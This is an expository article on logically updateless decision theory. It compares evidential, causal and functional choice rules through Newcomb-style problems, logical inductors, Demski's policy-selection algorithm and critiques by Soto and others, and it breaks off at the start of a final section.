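# Which decision theory should choose the policy in logically updateless decision theory?

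## Updateless choice, three decision theories and limited computation

Decision theory studies how an agent with goals and incomplete knowledge, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose among its options. The theory needs only a set of options, some beliefs about what would follow from each, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Logically updateless decision theory is a young branch of the subject about agents that choose a policy before doing most of their thinking and keep to it whatever they later conclude. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in response to each thing the agent might observe or conclude. Much of the work on this branch comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and from contributors to the web forum LessWrong.

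A logically updateless agent needs a standard for ranking policies at the start. The three main candidates are evidential, causal and functional decision theory. They agree about most everyday choices but disagree when something in the agent's surroundings has predicted or copied the agent, or shares a hidden cause with its behaviour.

### Three readings of "if"

All three theories have the agent maximise expected utility. For each option the agent multiplies the utility of every outcome by the probability of that outcome if it took the option, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. The difficulty lies in the word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat it as a blank that each theory fills in its own way. Write V for utility, E for expectation (an average weighted by probability), a for an action and x for what the agent has observed.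 The vertical bar means "given that". The three rules are then:

EDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a with the highest E(V | do(F(x) = a))

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent imagines learning that it took the action, updates its beliefs, and looks at how good the world then seems. Critics object that what an action is evidence for can differ from what it causes. For example, if someone who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill picks up the $1, she probably has a reason, perhaps a man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. But if she had simply taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

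Causal decision theory (CDT) treats an action as an intervention rather than as news. The do operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the action to a chosen value, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. An agent using CDT therefore needs a graph of what causes what as well as a probability distribution.

Functional decision theory (FDT) performs the same surgery on a different variable, F(x). F is the agent's decision function, the mathematical rule that turns beliefs and observations into a choice, and F(x) is its output on x wherever anyone computes it. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's result. To imagine the sum coming out differently, one has to imagine both displays changing. If both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one leaves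 the other pink. An FDT agent keeps the link between the sums, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, and drops the link between the colours.

Nobody knows how to draw the graph that FDT requires. If F returns a particular answer on x, it does so by logical necessity, so asking what would follow from a different answer means supposing something contradictory. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from one, and they assume that the agent receives the right graph as an input.

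### Newcomb's problem

The standard case for distinguishing these rules is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and has left it empty otherwise. She has gone, and the agent may now take box B or both boxes. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

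An EDT agent conditions on each action. Given that it takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw that and filled it; given that it takes both, she very probably left box B empty:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print the first figure as $999,000; their probabilities give $990,000.) This calculation requires the agent to give each action a nonzero probability beforehand. If it is already certain that it will take both boxes, it can't condition on taking one, because it gives that action probability zero.

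A CDT agent reasons that its action can't change the contents of box B, which are already fixed. If the box is full with probability p, taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent usually finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000.

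An FDT agent reaches the same two totals as the EDT agent by different reasoning. The predictor used a model of the agent, and that model gives the same output as F in 99 cases out of 100. When the agent supposes that F returns "one box", the prediction therefore changes along with the act. Taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the agent takes one. Newcomb's problem therefore separates CDT from the other two theories but doesn't separate EDT from FDT. Separating those two requires a case in which something correlates with the choice although nobody has computed or modelled the choice.

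The million does not settle the argument for everyone. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of the Yudkowsky and Soares paper, holds that the rational choice in such problems is to take both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and that most people who choose irrationally here happen to end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares judge the choice by how much money it earns. They admit that one can rig a problem to favour any rule, even one that picks the alphabetically first action, but reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action she foresees, however the agent reaches it. Further calculation will not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides differ over what a decision theory should be good at.

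The theories can all recommend taking one box if the agent chooses before the predictor makes her prediction. A CDT agent would then accept a binding commitment to take one box, because the commitment would cause the prediction. CDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether the agent chooses before or after the prediction.

### Choosing before looking

EDT's recommendation also depends on when the agent decides. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. An EDT agent that sees both boxes full conditions on what it sees, so it values one box at $1,000,000 and both at $1,001,000, and it takes both. The predictor foresees this, so such agents nearly always find box B empty. Before seeing the boxes, the same agent would have committed itself to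 taking only one, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would even pay to be blindfolded.

The LessWrong wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the general fault as dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent would sometimes choose differently if it could commit early than it does in the moment. Its example is counterfactual mugging, a bet in which a predictor asks for money after the agent has lost a coin toss. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, though both would have seen the value of agreeing before the toss.

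An updateless agent removes the conflict by judging policies from its earlier beliefs and following the best one whatever it later observes. In the transparent game, it compares policies before it sees the boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about either policy, "Leave the $1,000 if box B is full, take both if it is empty" has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while "Take both in any case" has an expected value of $11,000. The agent still evaluates policies by conditioning, as before, but it no longer conditions on what it sees.

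Wei Dai introduced the idea to this literature in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai pictured the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The agent cares about how certain other programs run, and some of these, including the physical universe, call the agent's program as a subroutine. For each possible output, the agent estimates how those programs would run if it returned that output on that input, and it returns the best one. It uses the input only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, and never rules out the worlds in which it would have received a different input.

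*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives formulas for two versions of the theory. Let h be a possible history of the programs the agent cares about, and let U(h) be its utility.

UDT 1.0: on input x, return the y that maximises Σ M(x, y, h) × U(h)

UDT 1.1: find the policy f that maximises Σ M(f, h) × U(h), then return f(x)

In the first formula, M(x, y, h) is the probability that history h would occur if the algorithm returned y on input x. In the second, M(f, h) is the probability of h if the algorithm followed the whole policy f. The search for f does not use x, and an agent that remembers f never has to calculate expected utility again.

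Dai moved from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1 because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In the LessWrong article's example, an experimenter flips a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should say $20 on both sides, but UDT 1.0 may not do so. Let q be the probability, in the agent's prior, that it would say $20 on tails, and suppose that the prior treats the two answers as unrelated. If the coin shows heads, saying $20 is worth 20q, averaged over both sides of the coin, and saying $10 is worth 10(1 − q). The agent therefore says $10 if q is below one third. The same calculation gives the same answer on tails, so the agent gets $10 when it could have had $20. UDT 1.0 would avoid this with a prior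 in which the two answers are strongly correlated, but nothing in the rule guarantees such a prior. UDT 1.1 chooses $20 on both sides because it compares the four policies directly. That policy pays $20, saying $10 on both sides pays $10, and the two mixed policies pay nothing.

### Two questions that come apart

"Updateless" specifies which beliefs an agent uses to judge its policies, while EDT, CDT and FDT are different rules for judging them. The transparent boxes example showed the effect of changing the beliefs while keeping the evidential rule. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) keeps the earlier beliefs fixed and shows that the choice of rule also makes a difference.

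Their example is a kind of blackmail. A researcher who can predict an automated trading agent perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus. Once deployed, the virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher deploys it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An ordinary CDT agent pays once the virus is in place, because paying saves it at least $50 million. The researcher predicts this and deploys the virus. An updateless CDT agent ranks the policies "pay" and "refuse" from its beliefs before any attack. If the researcher obtains the code after that point, the policy is among the causes of his prediction. Refusing then prevents the attack, so the agent refuses.

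If the researcher instead works from an earlier copy of the agent's original code, a policy chosen today cannot cause anything in that copy. Updateless CDT therefore holds the prediction fixed and pays again. An agent that supposes its algorithm returns "refuse" wherever anyone runs or examines it concludes that the researcher would have predicted refusal and stayed away. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly treat updateless decision theory as a combination of two insights, choosing whole policies and evaluating them by the algorithm's logical output as well as the physical act. Updateless CDT adopts the policy selection without the logical counterfactuals.

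With π for a policy and A for the agent's algorithm, the updateless versions of the three rules are:

Evidential: choose the π with the highest E(V | Policy = π)

Causal: choose the π with the highest E(V | do(Policy = π))

Functional: choose the π with the highest E(V | do(A = π))

McAllister's formulas are compatible with any of these. They contain a probability of histories "if" the algorithm followed f. Dai attributed that probability to what he called a mathematical intuition, which he left to be explained later.

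The published formula for FDT blurs the distinction somewhat. In the CDT rule, the observation x is to the right of the conditioning bar, as something the agent has learned. In the FDT rule, x appears only inside F(x), so an FDT agent facing two full boxes doesn't update on their being full and takes only one. Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranks policies. FDT as published is therefore both functional and updateless, and part of its advantage over ordinary EDT and CDT comes from updatelessness, which EDT and CDT could also adopt.

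### Not knowing what one could work out

So far the agent has not updated on things it observed, such as a full box or the result of a coin flip. A logically updateless agent also does not update on the results of its own calculations, so it needs beliefs from before it knew those results.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer whose program one knows but whose output one does not. If the output depends on a coin toss that one did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and no amount of thinking will remove it. The uncertainty is logical if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, because one could work out the answer by thinking alone, given enough time.

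Bayesian probability, the standard theory of belief, can handle the coin but not the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If B is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A consistent Bayesian must then be as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the Bayesian must be equally sure of its denial. In either case, the Bayesian can't give B the sensible probability of about 10%. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

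To be updateless about a coin flip, an agent goes back to its prior, in which heads had probability one half. But an ordinary prior already assigns probability 0 or 1 to every claim about the digit of pi, so however far back the agent goes, it is never uncertain about mathematics.

The agent's own choice raises the same difficulty. A deterministic program's action follows from its code, so a reasoner who knows the code and all its logical consequences gives probability zero to every other action. Soares and Fallenstein note that conditioning on those actions is then undefined. An agent therefore needs some logical ignorance to compare its options by conditioning.

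One response is to apply the law about implication only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this permits intermediate probabilities but does not determine which ones to hold before the proof.

### Beliefs as market prices

Their own answer is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the statements of a formal language and revises them day by day. It is modelled on a stock market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents.

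*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) briefly defines logical inductors. A theorem prover works slowly through the consequences of some set of axioms, and each day's list of proved statements contains the previous day's. A market publishes a list of prices each day. A trader is a strategy for placing orders based on the day's prices. It must be efficient, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Here "possible" covers every assignment of true and false that the proofs so far leave open. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. The central theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such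 theorem prover.

Much follows from this requirement. Suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for large n. A trader could sell one such share every day. About one share in ten would end up costing it a dollar, so it would gain some 20 cents a share on average, without end. A logical inductor's prices cannot be exploited this way, so if there is no efficient way to predict late digits, its prices for them approach 10 cents. Every price also settles to a limit, because a trader could profit without end from a price that kept swinging up and down by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, including the law about implication, but earlier prices need not, which leaves room for doubt about a digit.

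Logical inductors also learn to trust their later prices over their present ones. An updateless agent can accept that the later prices are more accurate. It still judges policies from earlier beliefs because predictors and copies may respond to the whole policy, including what it prescribes for conclusions the agent will never reach.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their construction "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledge that it wastes computing resources, that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that it is not a method for making decisions.

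*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a forum post, identifies a further obstacle to updateless choice. A Bayesian's current beliefs are a prior updated on observations, so one can recover the prior by setting the observations aside. A logical inductor has no such prior to recover. Its prices on day 100 result from the trading and proofs up to that day, and they are not guaranteed to equal the day 10 prices conditioned on the theorems proved in between. An earlier construction, the universal inductor, was meant to provide a Bayesian sort of prior, but according to the post it does not work for this purpose.

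The agent still has the price lists of earlier days. A very early list is a poor guide, because the criterion constrains prices only in the long run, and prices in the first thousand days could be almost anything. A late list already includes the answers that the agent wanted to choose without using. To be updateless about its own calculations, the agent has to pick a day in between and judge its policies by that day's prices.

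## How an early stage chooses a policy, and what the scheme leaves open

Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned this idea into an algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The algorithm runs a logical inductor for a short time (the early stage) and uses its prices to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer (the late stage) and applies the policy to the later prices.

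### The algorithm

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems, numbered from 1. For problem n, the late stage runs for n days and the early stage for f(n) days, where f(n) is far smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log(n). If the logarithm is base 2 and rounded down, the early stage for problem 1,000,000 runs for 19 days and the late stage for a million.

Write U(n) for the agent's utility on problem n, P(n) for the inductor's price list on day n, Π(n) for the set of policies on offer, and Eₘ for an expectation based on the prices of day m. With m = f(n), the algorithm has three lines:

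best(n) = the p in Π(n) with the highest Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

policy(n) = a random member of Π(n) if n is an exploration round, otherwise best(n)

action(n) = policy(n) applied to P(n)

Each policy is a program that takes a price list and returns an action. In the first line, the early stage calculates the expected utility of each policy, given that the agent follows it, and picks the policy with the highest.

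The line refers to x rather than n because statements about problem 1,000,000 may be too long for a 19-day-old market to trade. The number 19 is short enough, so the early stage uses statements about an unspecified problem x whose early stage lasts 19 days, which could be any problem from 524,288 to 1,048,575. This uncertainty does the agent little harm, since the chosen policy can use the true n later. To get good prices for such statements so soon, Demski assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that traders cannot exploit even if their computing time grows exponentially.

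The second line makes the agent try a random policy now and then, so every policy keeps a nonzero probability, which conditioning requires. Nobody can predict the exploration rounds from the early prices, but anyone who computes for longer can predict them. *Predictable Exploration*, an earlier post that sketches the two-stage scheme, presents this as one advantage, because the agent learns how others respond to a policy they can predict.

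The third line uses the later thinking. Suppose problem n pays $1 for correctly guessing whether some distant digit of pi is even, and only the late stage has time to compute the digit. The early stage values "say even" and "say odd" at about 50 cents each, but it values "say whichever is more likely under P(n)" at nearly $1, because a logical inductor learns to trust its later prices. The agent chooses that policy and usually wins the dollar. Most of the policies Demski is interested in are simple programs like this one, which leave the hard thinking to the late stage.

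Demski called the scheme "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though one that solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew. When a commenter asked how it differed from UDT2, an older proposal, Demski answered that one can define policy selection precisely, and that it is only mostly updateless, with f setting how updateless it is.

### Why the set of policies must grow slowly

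Π(n) has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy. But if it grows too fast, the agent will tend to choose policies whose value it has overestimated. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, each of which would really earn $10, and the early estimates are off by up to $5 in either direction. The highest estimate will be close to $15, but the agent will get $10. The estimate for any one policy may improve with time, but if new policies arrive faster than the market's estimates of them improve, the agent will keep choosing new policies that it has overestimated.

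Demski relies on traders to correct this. If the winning policy regularly earned less than its estimate by δ, a trader could profit by betting against it. The trader may be unable to tell exactly which policy will win, because logical induction requires its orders to vary continuously with prices. But it can find every policy whose estimate is within a smaller margin ε of the highest, and bet that all of them are overrated. No trader can profit indefinitely against a logical inductor in this way, so the overestimate has to shrink.

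However, the trader needs time to search the set, and it has little at an early stage. Π(n) must therefore grow slowly enough for an efficient trader to search it with an ever smaller ε. Demski does not calculate the rate and says only that a suitable one quite likely exists, so this part of the scheme is a proof sketch.

The algorithm also does not specify f, which determines when the early stage stops, or the choice rule, which determines what it means to suppose, in the first line, that the agent follows policy p.

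### When the early stage should stop

A case from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why f matters. An agent can take $5 or $10. Before acting, it learns a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor has far more computing power than the agent but never learns b. If b = 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor predicted that the agent would take the $5 if b were 0.

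Suppose that the predictor is always right. Before the agent knows b, the two policies that matter have these values:

$5 if b = 0, $10 if b = 1: 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50

$10 in either case: $10

The early stage chooses the first policy if it stops after the prices reflect how the predictor works but before b arrives. If it runs until b is known and b is 0, it compares $5 with $10 and takes the $10. The predictor foresees this, so the agent loses the $100 whenever b = 1. If the early stage stops much too soon, its prices contain no reliable information about the predictor and may favour either policy. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the same aim for a bet on a mathematical fact: the agent should be updateless enough to pay when the bet goes against it, but not so updateless that it doesn't know the problem's structure and does something random.

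A slower-growing f protects the agent against learning easier answers too soon, but it also makes the early prices take longer to become any good. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the early stage does not reach its thousandth day until the problem number has 302 digits. Demski's results are about the policy the agent eventually settles on, and a slow f can delay that for a very long time. He regards this as a real trade-off, and his objection to his scheme is that it gives no guidance on choosing f.

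There may also be no good value of f, because a single cut-off sorts facts only by how long they take to learn. If the agent would learn b before it learned how the predictor works, every early stage would either know too little about the predictor or already know b.

Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) generalizes the question. An agent could update on some facts and ignore others, instead of updating on everything up to one date. Soto calls the choice of what to update on a "free parameter". He sees a basic conflict between learning, which helps an agent act effectively in the world, and staying uncertain, which lets it coordinate with the versions of itself that would have learned something else.

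Soto came to this view while working with Demski on an approach built on logical inductors. He lists a technical report from the project, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making* (2023), by himself, Demski and Alex Appel. A commenter on Soto's post describes the report's model as an ecosystem of participants who together optimise a data structure used to make decisions. Soto writes that the work only confirmed how basic the trade-off is. Neither description specifies whether the participants judge policies by conditioning or by some other supposition. Soto's free parameter is the first of the two settings, and fixing it would still leave the choice rule undecided.

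One commenter objected that information should never harm a properly updateless agent, because the agent responds to it as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent has no reason to avoid learning things. But it has to decide beforehand which information its actions will depend on, and it can get that decision wrong. In Demski's scheme, the agent makes this decision using the prices of day f(n), and later prices can affect its actions only in the ways that the chosen policy allows.

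### Attempts to do without a cut-off

In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage. The prices of day f(f(n)) would determine how to use the prices of day f(n), which would determine how to use P(n). For problem 1,000,000, the three stages would last 4 days, 19 days and a million days. *Predictable Exploration* had raised the possibility of such a chain and the question of which is the earliest stage one would trust with any power.

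Soto replied that he and his colleagues had tried something similar in an appendix to their report. Extra stages better protect the agent from learning something too soon, but they make the first stage earlier and its decisions sillier. In his view no general solution is possible, because a market may have updated on so little that it is too chaotic, or on so much that it already reflects the forbidden answer. To update on the right amount, the agent would already have to know which information it wants. It could know that only by thinking everything through, which defeats the purpose, or by happening to start with the right beliefs.

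An extra stage changes little because policies are programs. A 4-day early stage could already choose the policy "compute the prices of day 19 and use them to decide how to use P(n)". Ngo's proposal therefore amounts to moving the cut-off from day 19 to day 4 and making sure this policy is on the list.

Soto argues that no method works for every set of starting beliefs. He accepts that a particular f, or a particular way of delegating, may work well on the problems that agents actually meet. Demski would also rather consult human intuitions about what to be updateless about than look for a formula. He thinks an AI that updates too little could give up control to entities that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much could miss out on cooperation with distant agents that reason as it does.

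#### Planning for one's own calculations

A more ambitious idea is for the agent to choose a policy at the start that covers everything, including the results of all its own calculations. But choosing a policy also takes calculation, because the agent has to work out numbers such as each policy's expected utility before it can rank the policies. These numbers are unplanned observations, in the sense that they affect the agent's choice just as sensory data would, but the agent had no policy for responding to them. If it extends its policy to cover them, it has more policies to compare and needs further numbers to compare them.

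The list also grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no observations give about a million possible histories, and the policy needs an action for each. Adding twenty yes-or-no calculations brings the total to about a trillion.

UDT 1.01 is an algorithm designed for agents that will make some observations they haven't planned for. The agent uses whatever it has computed so far to adjust its actions in small steps, always towards higher expected utility overall, not just in its current branch. It should then do at least as well as an agent that committed itself in advance and ignored the unplanned information. However, the proof that UDT 1.01 is optimal needs strong assumptions, and the algorithm does not work with a logical inductor simply plugged in.

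Soto mentions unpublished results by the forum contributor Diffractor, in which updateless policies are not very hard to compute and do well in the long run. The results assume that there is not too much information that would be harmful to learn. This assumption may hold in many environments, but the cut-off matters most in those where it fails.

#### Updating on what the predictor holds fixed

Another approach is to start with no mathematical knowledge. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is given no theorems, and it learns a theory only when someone conditions it on that theory's statements. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build an updateless agent on one. The agent ends up updateless about which logical theory is true, when it should have been updateless about the outputs of computations.

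*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 forum post based partly on a discussion with Demski, questions whether full updatelessness is a sensible goal. The post's example is a bet on a bit. If the bit is 0, the agent is asked to pay $1. If the bit is 1, the agent receives $2, but only if it would have paid had the bit been 0. Before choosing a policy, the agent may look at an auxiliary bit, which matches the main bit 75% of the time.

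Suppose the auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agreeing to pay without looking is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent looks and sees a 1, agreeing is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it sees a 0, agreeing is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so it refuses and gets nothing. An agent that looks first therefore expects 0.5 × $1.25 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.625, which is 12.5 cents more than agreeing without looking is worth.

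Looking helps only because the auxiliary bit stays the same when the predictor imagines the main bit coming out differently. If she also imagined a different auxiliary bit, the agent would do better to choose its policy before looking. Let x be the information that she holds fixed, and let π be a policy for everything else. The general result is then:

max over π of E(V | π) ≤ E(max over π of E(V | x, π))

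On the left the agent picks one policy for all values of x, and on the right it picks the best policy for each value. The right side can't be lower, because the agent could pick the same policy for every value. This suggests that, instead of going by a date, the agent should update on everything the predictor holds fixed and choose a policy for the rest.

To follow this rule, an agent has to know what the predictor holds fixed, and finding out may take a lot of thought. The author also notes that the proof uses ordinary probabilities and does not quite apply to logical inductors.

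For mathematical facts, it may not even be clear what "held fixed" means. To ask what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different, a predictor must change some calculations and leave others alone. But the traders in an inductor compute pi in countless ways, some of them disguised, and changing every one would mean changing all of mathematics. If the predictor changes only the obvious calculations, an inductor will keep its old price for the digit if its traders mostly use disguised ones, but not if they rely on the obvious ones. The predictor may then reward one agent and not the other, although both reach the same conclusions about the real digit. The author considers such a problem unfair because the reward depends on how the agent thinks rather than on what it does.

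### The choice rule

Suppose that someone has settled on f. The first line of the algorithm still has to say what "if the agent follows p" means. Demski's line conditions on the policy, so as published the choice rule is evidential. Write S(m) for the output of the early-stage computation with cut-off m, wherever anyone carries it out. The quantity to maximise is then one of the following:

Evidential: Eₘ(U(x) | policy(x) = p, f(x) = m)

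Causal: Eₘ(U(x) | do(policy(x) = p), f(x) = m)

Functional: Eₘ(U(x) | do(S(m) = p), f(x) = m)

In the case with the bit b, the rule matters even when f stays the same. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast before the early stage runs, by running the same computation herself, and the early stage stops before b arrives. If the prices reflect how reliable she is, the policy of taking $5 when b = 0 is worth $57.50 under the evidential rule. The functional rule gives the same figure, since changing S(m) changes her forecast too. The causal rule holds the forecast fixed. If r is the probability that she has forecast the $5, taking $5 when b = 0 is worth $7.50 + $50r and always taking $10 is worth $10 + $50r, so the causal agent always takes $10.

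Changing the rule doesn't make up for a bad cut-off, either. Once the early stage knows that b = 0, the agent can no longer get the $100, and all three rules prefer $10 to $5. Soto similarly argues that FDT does not address how much an agent should learn before it chooses.

The three rules also need different inputs. The evidential rule needs only the prices and enough exploration to give each policy some probability. The causal rule also needs a causal graph, which prices alone do not provide. Prices might show that forecasts and policies nearly always match, but they would show the same match whether the policy caused the forecast, the forecast caused the policy, or something else caused both. In Demski's setting, U(x) is a computation whose steps need not follow the order of events in the world, so someone would have to specify which parts of it represent events after the choice.

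The functional rule depends on logical counterfactuals, which remain an unsolved problem. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* examines two approaches, one using graphical models and the other searching for proofs. As the disguised calculations of pi illustrate, when a computation is entangled with much of mathematics, there may be no natural place to stop making counterfactual changes.

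*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, which predates policy selection, assumes that this problem has a solution. The agent has a trusted set of axioms from which it can prove how much it would have earned with a different strategy. It treats each decision as one in an infinite sequence of similar problems and calculates the average that each strategy on a finite list would have earned so far. It switches only if another strategy is ahead by more than a small margin ε. If the averages converge and early mistakes don't affect the long-run average, the agent eventually stops switching, and its average ends up within ε of the best on the list.

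This method is updateless without an early stage, because the agent judges a strategy by its results across many problems, including those in which the mathematical facts turned out differently. Suppose the agent must decide whether to pay $100 whenever a digit of pi is even, and gets $10,000 whenever the digit is odd if it is the kind of agent that pays. Over consecutive digits, always paying earns an average of $4,950 per digit, assuming that half of them are even. But if the sequence contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time. The agent faces the same decision in both sequences, and the decision doesn't determine which sequence is the right one. Demski sees an advantage in policy selection because it produces similar behaviour without an arbitrary sequence. Policy selection also conditions on early prices, so it doesn't need a set of axioms about what would have happened.

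## Why the open choice is usually filled by evidential decision theory, and the rival readings

Demski's algorithm ranks policies by conditioning on them, so its choice rule is evidential. Some people who work on updateless decision theory (UDT) regard the whole theory as evidential decision theory applied to policies. Others base it on interventions. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, did not at first say which he meant.

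The evidential reading is tempting because two small changes to EDT's formula lead to UDT. Dropping the observation leaves E(V | Act = a), which is roughly UDT 1.0. Replacing the act with a policy then gives E(V | Policy = π), which is UDT 1.1. The causal and functional versions also need a graph or a logical counterfactual.

### What Dai proposed

Dai's original formula contains no conditional probability. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* he starts from the programs that call the agent's program, S, but he also counts what he calls logical consequences. If another program calls a different subroutine that always gives the same outputs as S, choosing the output of S also determines what that subroutine returns. A predictor's model of the agent could be such a subroutine.

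Dai's treatment of counterfactual mugging shows how much this leaves open. The agent starts with $100. If a coin lands heads, a predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, she adds $10,000 to the agent's balance, provided she predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. Let p be the probability that she predicts payment if S returns "pay", and q the probability that she predicts payment if S returns "refuse". Before the toss, the two outputs are worth:

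Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000p) = $50 + $5,000p

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + $10,000q) = $100 + $5,000q

The agent pays if p exceeds q by more than 0.01. An evidential reader takes p and q to be conditional probabilities. A functional reader gets them by setting the output of S wherever anyone computes it. A causal reader counts only the physical effects of the choice, so p equals q if the prediction came first, and the agent refuses. Dai's formula doesn't specify how to calculate p and q, so it fits all three readings.

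In later statements, Dai leans towards conditioning. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, has recalled that Dai declined to be a co-author partly because he did not endorse the paper's use of causal graphs to reason about impossible suppositions. As Soares remembered it, Dai was holding out for an account that would follow from conditioning on a logically uncertain probability distribution. Soares added that he had tried to make the paper's formal definition general enough to allow for this, although it was not the paper's emphasis.

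Dai gave his own version in a comment on *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023). He doesn't mind people calling FDT a version of UDT, but he doesn't endorse FDT as the best current theory or as the main foundation for further research, because it relies on logical counterfactuals when "EDT-style logical conditionals may be sufficient". He hedges this last claim because it is a hope about where research will lead.

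### Ignorance in place of counterfactuals

Demski makes a more general case for conditioning in the post that introduced policy selection. A theorist who describes a decision problem stands outside it and can compare the results of putting different agents into it, so for her the problem is a function that takes an agent as its input. An agent inside the problem is part of the world it reasons about, so from its perspective there is only the world as it is, with no input to vary.

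Theories with improved counterfactuals are meant to give the agent something like the theorist's view. Demski finds them fake because the word "counterfactual" is so loose that theorists can use it to build in whatever they think the agent ought to conclude. He thinks "EDT-like conditioning is all you'll have". But an agent can recover most of the theorist's view by going back to an early state and reasoning from there.

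The two calculators in the FDT paper, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, help explain why an early state is useful. Someone who hasn't done the sum expects the displays to match, so conditional on this one showing 7337, she expects 7337 on the other. Once she has done the sum, she can explain a 7337 only by a fault in this calculator, so she expects the other to show 7336. Her conditional probabilities no longer link the displays, although the calculators haven't changed. Similarly, an early state that has worked out neither the agent's policy nor the predictor's forecast of it can expect the two to match.

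Ignorance also preserves other links. If she knows that both calculators came from the same batch but has seen neither, learning that this one is pink makes it more likely that the other is too. FDT would drop this link, but conditional probabilities don't distinguish it from the link between the sums. So an evidential early stage keeps both unless it has learned something that makes one of them irrelevant.

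Demski also accepts that no early state is the correct one. Each level of processing power gives the agent a different view of the problem, though some of these views have most of the properties people want from counterfactuals. Under an evidential rule, the cut-off f(n) therefore affects both which facts the agent ignores and what it treats as depending on its policy.

Soares disagrees about what an agent loses by conditioning. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), he says that an algorithm does significantly better if it respects the causal structure downstream of its actions, which CDT and FDT do but EDT does not. It does better still, he thinks, if it respects the logical structure of the world, which only FDT does. Soares could be right that an agent would benefit from knowing this structure even if, as Demski says, nobody has explained how it could find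 out.

### Whether EDT and UDT answer the same question

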